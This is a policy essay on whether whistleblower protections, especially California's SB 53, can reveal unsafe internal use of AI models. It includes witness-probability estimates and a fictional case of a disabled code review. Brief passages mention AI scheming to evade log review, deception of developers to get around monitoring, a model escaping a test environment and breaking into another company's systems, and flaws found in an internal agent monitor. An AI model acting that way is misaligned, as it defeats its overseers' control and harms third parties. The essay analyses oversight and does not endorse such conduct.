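# Whistleblower protections as a window into AI companies' internal use of their models

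## Internal AI use and the case for relying on whistleblowers

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish people for reporting wrongdoing or danger at work. American states and the federal government have had such laws for decades, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have recently extended them to the companies that build the most capable AI models. Those companies use new models internally for weeks or months before the public can use them, and some models never go on sale. Some researchers, journalists and advocates have concluded that employees are the best and perhaps the only way for outsiders to learn that this internal use has become unsafe.

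### How companies use their own models

Internal use, or internal deployment, means that an AI company runs its own model for its own work, whether or not the public can also use that model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it more narrowly, as the use of systems available only inside the company. They also distinguish internal use, in which a model already does work the organisation values, from development, in which the model is still a project.

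Much of that work is programming. As of May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to its *When AI builds itself*. These companies also use some models internally that customers cannot buy. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed another model, called Model 2. Staff use it heavily for coding, generating data and tasks it carries out with some autonomy, and the company has no current plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

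People inside the companies have since begun arguing about the gap between internal and public models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released and that staff are discussing whether to keep future ones for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician used one such model, an unreleased research version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can check the proof, but they can't learn from it what else the model does at Anthropic or who supervises it.

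The models that AI companies use internally are often less restricted than their public products. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe." Kwon and Casper describe companies using "helpful-only" models for research, which comply with any request because nobody has trained them to refuse harmful ones. Internal models can also receive permissions that customers' chatbots don't get, such as reading the company's private code, writing to experimental code, starting training runs and calling on other AI systems. Employees with the right access can rewrite a model's standing instructions and so direct it toward a harmful goal, out of malice or carelessness. Companies also use these models to build the next ones, so a fault in internal use may later reach the public in a product.

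### What outsiders cannot observe

A public release produces evidence about a model even if the developer discloses nothing. Users complain, independent researchers run tests, journalists write about failures and competitors look for weaknesses. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use produces none of these signals, and that information leaves the company only when the company chooses to release it. They call the result an information asymmetry. The developer knows which systems exist, what they can do and how staff use them, and a regulator has no independent way to find out.

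This asymmetry tends to persist because a regulator must usually establish that a company or system falls within its jurisdiction before it can demand documents, and to do that it needs facts about computing power, capabilities and uses that it cannot yet demand. Kwon and Casper give the example of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress. The bill would let officials ask a developer for code, training data and the model itself, but they would first have to know which developer to ask. A company could run a powerful internal model for years in breach of the bill, and no one would detect it unless an insider spoke up or the company eventually released the system. In other dangerous industries, regulators get information routinely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear plants, and drug companies file their trial protocols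 with the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins.

Internal models also change without the pauses that a product launch imposes. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a system in January, then spends February fine-tuning it daily and connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be substantially different, but if the company judged each change too small to count, it has had no duty to disclose.

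California has partly closed the gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. The Act places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document setting out how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover extensive internal use, including the danger that a model will get around the company's oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The developer must also periodically send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

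Researchers disagree about how much this gives the state. Kwon and Casper object that officials receive summaries without the underlying test results or incident logs, and have no way to check the summaries. They add that the Act does not define "extensive" internal use. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law more favourably, as one that trusts companies to disclose their evidence and empowers government to verify it. But they too want California to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. On either reading, officials could hold a false summary for some time before they had reason to doubt it.

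### Protection, duty and reward

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people who report misconduct, illegal activity, fraud or other wrongdoing in an organisation. Those people are generally employees, and under this definition the law restricts how their employer responds to a report but does not require them to make one.

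A ban on retaliation differs from a duty to report and from a reward. SB 53 contains a duty to report, but it falls on the company, which has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident (one of four kinds of event listed in the Act) and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Some governments pay informants whose evidence leads to a penalty, whereas a remedy for retaliation mainly restores what the employer took away. A ban on retaliation therefore makes speaking up less risky but gives nobody a new reason to do it, so it works on people who already know something and are already partly inclined to tell it.

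### Useful, main or only

Writers who favour whistleblower protection for AI companies agree on the policy and differ a good deal on how much they expect from it.

The most modest position is that protected employees are one useful source among several. Bommasani and colleagues list whistleblower protections as one of three key instruments for transparency, along with third-party evaluations and public information-sharing. They expect developers to supply most of what outsiders learn, and employees to disclose things only "under exceptional circumstances". Bullock and Arnold (2025), commenting on an earlier draft of that study in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, also commend the protections as a light-touch measure that helps government get information about risks. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, writes that safe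 channels give government "a window into the conduct of companies" which it would otherwise lack. This position is modest enough that a handful of good reports from employees would support it, and little could refute it.

A stronger position is that employees are the main source of information about internal use. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) came close to this view in November 2025. It argued that SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. ARI does not rank the three, but much of this evidence depends on insiders. A journalist writing about an unreleased model needs sources inside the company, as Mills did, and an attorney general's suspicions must be based on some information.

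Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to drafting whistleblower statutes, say that employees are "significantly better able to detect risks than hypothetical regulators". They cite evidence from other industries, where whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud and internal audits only 16.5%. The comparison is encouraging but a weak guide to AI. The percentages cover only detected fraud, so they don't show how much went unreported. Fraud is also an old offence that most accountants would recognise, while Ganz and Koch stress that AI risks are novel and that legislation has not caught up with them. They add that an agency with the power to act on reports is equally important.

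Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says that strong support for whistleblowers is "likely the only way" the public, regulators and even AI workers might find out whether companies are applying their voluntary safety standards. It calls whistleblowers vital for identifying dangers from internal deployment, since a catastrophic risk could emerge long before a release. Kwon and Casper write that internal observers "may be the only reliable source of information about violations". Two non-binding resolutions quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* make the weaker claim that, without government oversight, AI employees are "among the few individuals" able to hold their companies accountable.

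The Transformer article appeared a few weeks before SB 53 took effect, and its "only" is no longer literally true. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored them. The findings appeared in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The public also knows about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it. Both disclosures depended on the companies' consent. Any of the four could have withdrawn from METR's exercise without the public hearing of it, and each could redact its own non-public information. Anthropic also redacts the public versions of its risk reports. It says in one of them that its technical employees can read the redacted passages, so many people can compare the full text with what they see at work.

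The claim is strongest when it concerns facts that a company is hiding or has itself failed to notice. Suppose a company's internal practice differs from what it has told the public or the state, and the model involved has no outside users. An employee may then be the only person who both knows about the discrepancy and can report it without the company's permission, and legal protection may determine whether the employee does. The claim therefore depends on both what insiders know and how the law affects them, and insiders could have the knowledge without the law influencing whether they report it. The researchers and employees who spoke to Mills went to a reporter, and nothing in her account suggests that a statute prompted them to.

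### Five steps from a problem to a remedy

Kwon and Casper call insiders perhaps the only reliable source, but they doubt that reports will arrive when regulators need them. They write that whistleblower protections depend on insiders who recognise a problem, understand its significance under the rules and accept the career risk that remains despite legal protection. The two views are compatible, since insiders may be the best source available and still not report what they know.

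For illustration, if each of the three conditions had an independent 50% chance of being met, a given witness would come forward one time in eight. With four witnesses acting independently, the chance that at least one came forward would be about 41%. But colleagues are seldom independent. They look at the same dashboards, hold shares in the same company and hear the same reassurances from the same managers, so all four may stay silent for the same reason.

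Once the law and the recipient come into it, a report has five steps to survive:

1. Someone inside the company notices that something is wrong.
2. The person and the report both qualify for legal protection.
3. The person chooses a recipient, such as a manager, the company's internal channel for concerns or a public authority.
4. The recipient understands the report and responds to it.
5. The person withstands any retaliation, with whatever remedies the law offers.

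The later steps also affect the earlier ones, because fear of being fired can stop an employee from reporting at all. So can the expectation of being ignored, which Ganz and Koch consider the primary deterrent to whistleblowing.

### An invented example

The following case is fictional, and its facts stay the same throughout.

A large frontier developer has its headquarters in San Francisco and an office in Dublin. It lets an unreleased model change the code it uses to train its AI systems. In its published framework, the company promises that a human will review every such change, but the review has been switched off for the past three weeks. No harm has occurred, but the company has stated in its summary to the Office of Emergency Services that the review is on.

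An outsider who compared the framework with the summary would find them consistent. There are no customers to notice odd behaviour and no accident to investigate. The evidence that review has stopped is in the company's own systems and known to the people who work with them.

Four of those people might report it. The first is a safety researcher in San Francisco who studies the risks of the company's models. The second is an infrastructure engineer in the same office who helps run the systems the model works on and has no safety duties. The third is an evaluator, also in San Francisco, who tests models for the company as a contractor, not an employee. The fourth is an engineer in the Dublin office who would look to EU rules for protection.

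## Noticing a problem: what employees can see

To notice a breach, an employee usually has to know both what the company is doing and what it said it would do. In the invented case, the employee would have to know that the review is off and that the company has said it is on. Engineers tend to know what the systems are doing, while the lawyers and policy staff who tend to know what the company has promised may rarely talk to them.

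### Who knows what

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list 15 questions about internal models under four headings: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They wrote the list for companies deciding what to publish or send to regulators, but it also works as an inventory of what an employee might know. They don't match the questions to jobs, and they note that AI companies' structures vary too widely for the same team to be the right one to handle the reporting at every company. The right-hand column below is therefore inferred from what each job normally involves.

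| Heading | What an outsider would want to know | Staff most likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the internal model relates to the public ones | Researchers who trained it |
| Capabilities | Its scores on tests of AI research and programming | Evaluators |
| Capabilities | How much of the computing used to run models inside the company goes to internal ones | Infrastructure staff, senior managers |
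| Capabilities | Where it is much stronger than public models | Evaluators, everyday users |
| Usage | Which tasks it does | Teams that use it |
| Usage | How long it works without human steering | Its users, engineers who run AI agents |
| Usage | What share of changes to the training code a human expert reviews, and how | Engineers who maintain that code, reviewers |
| Safety mitigations | Which safeguards are in place | Safety and security teams |
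| Safety mitigations | How the company has tried to break them | Staff who run those tests |
| Safety mitigations | Results of tests for misaligned behaviour and for how easily people can monitor the model | Safety researchers, evaluators |
| Governance | Which uses the company prohibits | Anyone with access to the model |
| Governance | Rules for staff and channels for reporting incidents | Nearly all staff |
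| Governance | Which behaviours the company watches for, and its planned response | Monitoring and incident teams |
| Governance | How often it revises its practices | Compliance staff, managers |
| Governance | Who has access | Security staff who grant it |

Nearly everyone would know the rules, but knowledge of whether people and models follow them is scattered across half a dozen teams.

The question about human review applies directly to the invented case. It is one of four that Charnock and colleagues would have companies answer first, because outsiders would learn a lot from the answers and the burden on the company would be small. An engineer could probably work out the answer from the code's change history, without help from the safety team.

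### Knowing about a model and knowing about a fault

The easiest thing for employees to know is that a model exists. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix and colleagues describe three levels of access: the whole company, selected teams, or a few individuals such as the chief executive and the board. They found too little public information to say how companies stage access in practice. Mythos Preview seems to have come close to company-wide use. An early version became available inside Anthropic on 24 February 2026, according to Maheshwari and colleagues, and the company tested its alignment for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. Many people at Anthropic and OpenAI also seem to know about the stronger unreleased models, judging by how many spoke to Mills.

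Variants of a model are harder to keep track of. Stix and colleagues write that some companies appear to let staff fine-tune base models (train them further for a particular purpose), and that other staff might then reuse the resulting models without checking them. Charnock and colleagues expect much of the cost of reporting on internal models to come at the start, when a company compiles an inventory of them. This implies that some companies don't have a complete inventory, in which case no employee could say with confidence which models are running.

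Fewer people know a model's permissions. Users see what the model does for them, while the engineers who connect it to code, computing power and other AI systems know what else it could do. But Kwon and Casper point out that when a model holds several such permissions, no single checkpoint captures the combined risk. Each engineer may have granted one reasonable permission without anyone considering them all together.

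Employees can also know that a safeguard exists without knowing whether it works. David Rein, who works for METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's staff presumably didn't know about these vulnerabilities, or they would have fixed them. A lack of employee complaints about a safeguard is therefore weak evidence that it works. Employees can more easily notice that a safeguard is switched off than that it is running but failing.

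Evaluators and safety researchers know what the company's tests found, but if the company never ran a test, they have no result to leak. Charnock and colleagues pass on a warning from METR that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely, since they might have to disclose something unflattering.

Vague promises also make breaches harder to see. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how an outside firm could check whether an AI company follows its own framework, and warns that key commitments may be too open to interpretation to measure. OpenAI called the risk thresholds in its first framework "speculative", and Anthropic wrote in its own that it "may" ask outside experts before making final decisions about a model's capabilities and safeguards. An employee who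 watched Anthropic make such a decision without outside experts would not have seen a breach. The invented company promised that a human would review every change, which is clearer than many real commitments, so its employees can recognise a breach more easily than most.

The summaries that SB 53 requires are confidential, so very few people know what the company told regulators. Inside the company, only the legal and policy staff who write the summaries and the managers who approve them need access. Those people rely on technical teams for the facts. Homewood and colleagues describe a gap in knowledge between the people who carry out a framework and almost everyone else, including senior managers and the board. A company can therefore send the state a false summary that its managers believed when they approved it.

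Charnock and colleagues think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, because a written record could later count against them. That deterrent works only if somebody who knows the facts can read the record. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that companies describe their defences against malicious insiders in a confidential annex that most staff cannot read, since a public description could guide such an insider. This is sensible security, but it also prevents honest employees from checking whether the annex is true.

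### Secrecy between teams

The most detailed evidence of companies restricting what their own staff can see concerns OpenAI in 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) recounts a Financial Times report from that July, based on unnamed people close to the company, that OpenAI had tightened its controls on sensitive information and was vetting staff more thoroughly. OpenAI was worried about corporate espionage and reportedly sped up its plans after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January.

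While OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model, only employees it had cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. The company called this approach "information tenting". "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. OpenAI has since refined the policy but kept the principle. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the policy separates even senior staff from one another, depending on the project.

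These three articles appear to rest on the same Financial Times reporting, so they amount to one piece of evidence. French-Owen, an engineer on the team that launched OpenAI's programming product Codex, gave a separate account. Gizmodo's 2025 summary of it describes a company that divides its information among separate Slack workspaces with layers of permissions. Both accounts concern OpenAI more than a year ago, and other developers may be more open with their staff. Mythos Preview's wide use inside Anthropic suggests that Anthropic sometimes is.

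Secrecy rules like OpenAI's probably hide details better than they hide whole models. An employee without access to a project may well hear that a powerful new system exists, since colleagues gossip and the system's output turns up in their work, but is much less likely to hear about a particular failure in its monitoring.

Companies still have good reasons to restrict access, since someone who can use a dangerous model without its safety training could misuse it or steal it. Maheshwari and colleagues want companies to tell regulators how many people have access at each level. Stix and colleagues accept that limiting a model to selected teams can reduce the danger from unchecked access, but they warn that it may also limit accountability and oversight of what those teams do. They expect little or no meaningful oversight if only leadership has access and everyone has signed a strong non-disclosure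 agreement. Cutting access from 500 people to 20, for example, leaves fewer people who could steal the model or witness a problem.

### Fewer researchers, more logs

Automating AI research could leave even fewer employees able to notice a problem. Stix and colleagues describe companies using internal models first to answer employees' questions, then to take over part of a task, and then to work as independent colleagues that might eventually replace entire teams. They expect companies to hand over more of AI research as the systems improve, which would gradually reduce human involvement and oversight even if nobody intended that. They also suggest that an internal model's only users could be other AI systems.

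When people write and review code, many of them may become uneasy about it. They argue over a change, ask why it is urgent and complain to friends on other teams. If one model writes the change and another approves it, those conversations don't happen. At Anthropic, where Claude already writes most of the code, the number of people who could notice a problem depends largely on how much review humans still do. Maheshwari and colleagues also expect that automated research could move too fast for the remaining staff to supervise properly.

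AI systems can leave far better records than people do, because a company can log every command an AI agent runs, while two researchers who agree over lunch to skip a check leave no record. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI has publicly described how it monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment, and has also described the teams that handle safety oversight and security incidents. An employee with access to agent logs could learn about far more activity than a manager could once have observed, and in much less time.

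This reply is right about the amount of evidence, but somebody still has to read it. A company may give only a few people access, or leave most of the reading to another AI model. The logs may also fail to reveal the most important problems. Stix and colleagues warn about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system would try to avoid detection, so staff who read its logs might find nothing wrong. Human decisions, such as switching off a review, are much easier to find in logs because the people who make them usually have no reason to hide them from the logging system. On balance, the invented company's fault would probably still be easy to find under automation, though fewer people would have a reason to look for it.

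### How many witnesses it takes

A simple calculation shows how much the number of witnesses could matter. Suppose that n people know about a problem and that each reports it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one of them stays silent is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one report is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each witness has a 2% chance of reporting, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one report is about 10% with five witnesses, 33% with 20 and over 99% with 500. At that rate, a fact known to the whole company will almost certainly get out, but one known only to a small team probably won't. The result is sensitive to the reporting rate, and if each person's chance of reporting is only one in a thousand, 500 witnesses give a 39% chance of a report.

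Automation changes both the number of people who can see a problem and the chance that each of them reports it. Suppose 40 engineers used to review changes to the training code, and six people who read logs now do the job instead. If each person has a 2% chance of reporting a problem, the chance that at least one does falls from 55% to 11%. Good logs might make the six surer of what they saw and so more likely to report it, but each would need an almost 13% chance of reporting, about six times as high as before, to bring the overall chance back to 55%.

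The formula also assumes that each witness decides alone, but colleagues influence one another. Homewood and colleagues list reasons why staff might withhold information from an outside reviewer, including fear of retaliation, the wish to keep a high salary, doubt that speaking up would change anything, and a "code of silence" among colleagues. They cite research which found that employees may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward. They extend this finding to AI companies themselves, suggesting that a model launch or a rise in the company's market value could be such a reward. Their discussion concerns employees whom the company has asked to cooperate with a reviewer. The same pressures are probably stronger on someone who approaches an outside authority without the company's approval. However, they also note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept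 from senior management, so people who stay silent with their bosses may still talk to somebody else.

When the same pressures act on every witness, the chance of a report is lower than the formula gives. Suppose that loyalty and shared wealth keep every witness quiet in nine companies out of ten, and that each witness in the tenth has a 20% chance of reporting. The average chance per witness is still 2%, but with 20 witnesses the chance of at least one report is about 10%, compared with 33% if they decided independently. With 500 witnesses it is still about 10%, because adding witnesses doesn't help in a company where nobody will report. In the extreme case, all the witnesses make the same choice, and the chance of a report is 2% however many there are.

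Dependence can also raise the chance of a report. Colleagues might agree that one of them will report so that the others needn't, which makes a report more likely than the formula predicts. But with 20 witnesses at 2% each, the chance of at least one report can't exceed 20 times 2%, or 40%, so dependence can raise the 33% by at most seven points, while it can lower it by up to 31. It doesn't help much if one person's report emboldens others, because somebody still has to make the first. Colleagues who talk beforehand could do more good by persuading one another that the problem is real, which would raise p itself, but tenting makes those conversations less likely.

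### What the four people would see

In the invented case, the infrastructure engineer in San Francisco is the most likely to notice that the review has been turned off, because the engineer helps run the systems where it should happen. But the engineer may assume that a manager approved the change. The engineer may also never have read the company's framework, which has little to do with their daily work, and probably hasn't seen the summary sent to the Office of Emergency Services.

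The safety researcher is more likely to know the framework and would see at once why the missing review matters. But the researcher studies the models' risks and may have no reason to look through the code's change history. A researcher who contributed to the risk assessment behind the summary would probably be the only one of the four who could recognise that the company has told the state something false.

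How much the evaluator can see depends on the contract. Stix and colleagues note that even when a whole company has access to a model, contractors may not, depending on the terms they have signed. Tests might show the evaluator that the model sometimes makes changes nobody asked for, which would make human review more important, but they wouldn't show whether anyone at the company is still doing that review.

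How much the engineer in Dublin can see depends on how the company divides its work. If both offices share the same code and tools, this engineer can see as much as the infrastructure engineer in San Francisco, but if the training code belongs to a closed project, the Dublin engineer may see nothing.

Even if all four found out and each had a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that any of them did would be only about 8%. The infrastructure engineer and the safety researcher might be able to piece the breach together by talking to each other. Under the rules OpenAI applied to o1, they could have had that conversation in a shared office only if the company had cleared both for the project. Without that conversation, a report would most likely have to come from the infrastructure engineer, and SB 53's own protection depends on having safety duties, which this engineer doesn't have.

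## Deciding whether a report is protected in California

An employee in California who wants to report that their company has switched off human review needs to know whether state law protects both people in their job and that kind of report. Two sets of rules apply, with different tests, so an employee who fails one may still pass the other.

### Two routes to protection

The older rule, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. An employer may not punish an employee for telling the government, or certain people inside the company, about something the employee has reasonable cause to believe is illegal. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, published while SB 53 was still a bill, calls this the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies but also identifies a gap. Suppose a company's own tests show that its model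 is extremely effective at helping someone make a bioweapon, and the company releases it anyway. If the release breaks no law, section 1102.5 does not protect a tester who warns the government.

SB 53 partly fills this gap by adding sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), protects covered employees, who are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

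This gives employees two routes. Any employee can report a suspected violation of law, including a violation of SB 53 (the violation route). Only a covered employee can report a danger where nobody has broken the law (the danger route). Covered employees can use both routes, because section 1107.1 also protects their reports of SB 53 violations. The same section preserves everyone else's rights under section 1102.5, explicitly including the right to report SB 53 violations. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, neither route explicitly protects an employee who goes public.

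Both routes require the employee to have "reasonable cause to believe", which means the belief must be reasonable given the facts they know, even if it turns out to be wrong. LawAI considers this test friendly to whistleblowers, though sincerity alone doesn't meet it. SB 53 lets a covered employee use the company's anonymous internal channel on a good-faith belief alone. But an employee who used the channel in good faith without reasonable cause would have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identified and punished them.

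The danger route also requires the employer to be a frontier developer. In January 2026, LawAI listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Anthropic had already told legislators that the bill would govern developers like itself. The law uses computing power to decide which companies qualify, so a company's engineers may know that it qualifies before the public does.

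### Catastrophic risk

The danger route requires a catastrophic risk, and the Labor Code's definition has five elements:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. It comes from the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a foundation model, which is a general-purpose model trained on broad data.
3. The company's activity would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to destroying or damaging more than $1 billion worth of property. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count.
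4. All of that harm would come from a single incident.
5. In that incident, the model would do one of three things. It would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

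The definition leaves out risks from information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model. It also leaves out risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm.

Internal use clearly qualifies, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists development and use as well as deployment, which the law limits to giving a model to third parties. The definition also covers any foundation model that a frontier developer works with, including models too small to count as frontier models. A covered employee could therefore report a danger from a small internal model that SB 53's publication rules don't cover.

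The statute sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. A 1% chance of an incident that kills 1,000 people could qualify if a court considered that chance material, while a near-certain incident that kills 40 could not. The expected number of deaths is 10 in the first case and about 40 in the second. LawAI calls the 50-person threshold unprecedented. It also worries that employees will stay silent because nobody can confidently estimate how many people a new kind of AI failure would hurt.

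The single-incident requirement also excludes some large harms. LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels at different times. It also points out that the definition excludes cyberattacks of any size if a person directs the model to carry them out. Help with conventional explosives isn't among the three listed behaviours, even if a terrorist could use that help to kill hundreds.

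Business groups objected to the same wording for the opposite reason. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations complained that "specific and substantial danger" was inherently subjective, and that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk. Their letter appears in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The complaint has some merit, but the uncertainty probably hurts employees more than companies, because an employee has to guess how a court will read the phrase before risking their job.

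### Critical safety incidents

A critical safety incident is one of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

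The first three require harm, but the fourth does not. In the Labor Code's version, damage to property is also enough in the first.

SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" to determine which events a company must report to the state and which employees can use the danger route, since a covered employee is someone responsible for handling the risk of such incidents. The term doesn't limit what those employees may report. Much of the public argument about SB 53 confuses the two uses.

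An event in July 2026 suggests how narrow the list is. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*, OpenAI acknowledged that one of its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Assuming the break-in injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage, it would be a critical safety incident only if the model had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth category describes. A covered employee could still cite it as evidence of a catastrophic risk, because it suggests that the model can carry out a cyberattack without human oversight.

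### Duties that employees can report a company for breaking

SB 53's rules for developers make the violation route much more useful than it was before 2026, because employees can report a company for breaking any of its new duties. Several of these duties apply to companies' internal use of their models.

| Duty | Companies that owe it | How it applies to internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the published frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The framework must cover decisions to use a model extensively inside the company, security for unreleased models, and catastrophic risk from internal use |
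| Publish material changes to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days | Large frontier developers | Covers changes to promises about internal models |
| Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | The state's reporting form must ask whether internal use was involved |
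| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | All frontier developers | Covers risks from models that nobody outside can use |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework | Large frontier developers | Covers claims about internal safeguards |

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report when they make a new model available to outsiders, but not when they use it only internally.

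The duty to follow the safety framework matters most here. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that a company could break its own safety policy, and create a clear risk, without breaking any law. SB 53 now makes the framework binding, so an employee who sees a large developer break a promise in it has seen a violation of state law. LawAI adds that employees can for the first time correct what companies say about their safety frameworks and incident reports, though only by telling the authorities or people inside the company.

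The violation route will probably protect more useful reports about internal use than the danger route. Thousands of employees can use it, while the danger route covers an uncertain number of safety staff. A violation is also easier to show. An engineer can often establish that a company promised a check and stopped doing it, but even an expert may struggle to show that the missing check creates a substantial danger to more than 50 people.

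Employees still need the danger route where a company has promised nothing. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, object that developers don't have to report the specifics of a catastrophic risk, or update an assessment when they discover a new one, until harm has occurred. That leaves a loosely defined group of employees with the moral burden of reporting the risk. The developer's framework could impose stricter duties, but only if the developer chooses to include them.

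### Where the violation route fails

SB 53 does little to stop companies from writing vague frameworks that are hard to violate. It lists the subjects a framework must address and requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" them, but sets no minimum standard for most of them. According to Ziosi and colleagues, California still had to decide in November 2026, among other things, how detailed these documents should be.

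A company can also avoid breaching its framework by weakening or removing a promise before it stops the reviews it promised. It has 30 days to publish a material change to the framework and the reasons for it. The invented company switched off its review three weeks ago, so it might claim that it had changed its policy and still had nine days to publish the change. That claim would be hard to believe without a record of the decision, and it wouldn't explain why the company told the state that the review was on.

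The rule on false statements exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If the invented company's managers reasonably believed that the review was running when they approved the summary, the false summary may not have broken the law. But SB 53 has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so the missing review is a violation whatever the managers believed. An employee who has seen both the summary and the disabled review would probably have reasonable cause to suspect a violation, even without knowing whether the managers were honest.

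Most employees will never see the confidential summary, though, and an engineer who hasn't seen it can hardly have reasonable cause to believe it is false. A company that hasn't assessed a particular internal use may also have nothing to summarise, because the duty covers only assessments that exist.

The same problem affects incidents. An employee can report that the company failed to tell the state about a critical safety incident, but needs some reason to think so. LawAI suggests that this gives companies an incentive to tell staff when an incident has been reported to the state, because employees who don't know may take it to the Attorney General unnecessarily.

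### How the bill lost its contractors

Early drafts of the bill protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which investigated how the bill changed. Lawmakers replaced dozens of lines between 2 and 5 September 2025. The final version protects only employees who are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, though all employees keep the rights they already had under section 1102.5.

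The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes in its analysis for a hearing on 11 September and attributed them to opponents' concerns. Besides removing contractors, lawmakers narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm and added the good-faith exception for false statements. They also removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and had companies send the state confidential summaries instead. The committee noted that the bill no longer protected whistleblowers from third parties, such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. It also warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

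The enacted law protects fewer kinds of worker than the early drafts did, but it lets those workers report more violations. The version that LawAI analysed in its earlier article required a risk to more than 100 people, and it protected reports about false statements but had no framework for companies to follow. The enacted law lowers the threshold to more than 50 people and lets employees report breaches of any duty it places on developers.

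Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details of the late changes, and his spokesperson would not name the people or organisations involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that AI companies had argued that protected insiders might reveal proprietary information. Gandhi worried that if too many people qualified, more would use the protections unfairly, and said the sponsors wanted to protect the public while taking the companies' concern about trade secrets seriously.

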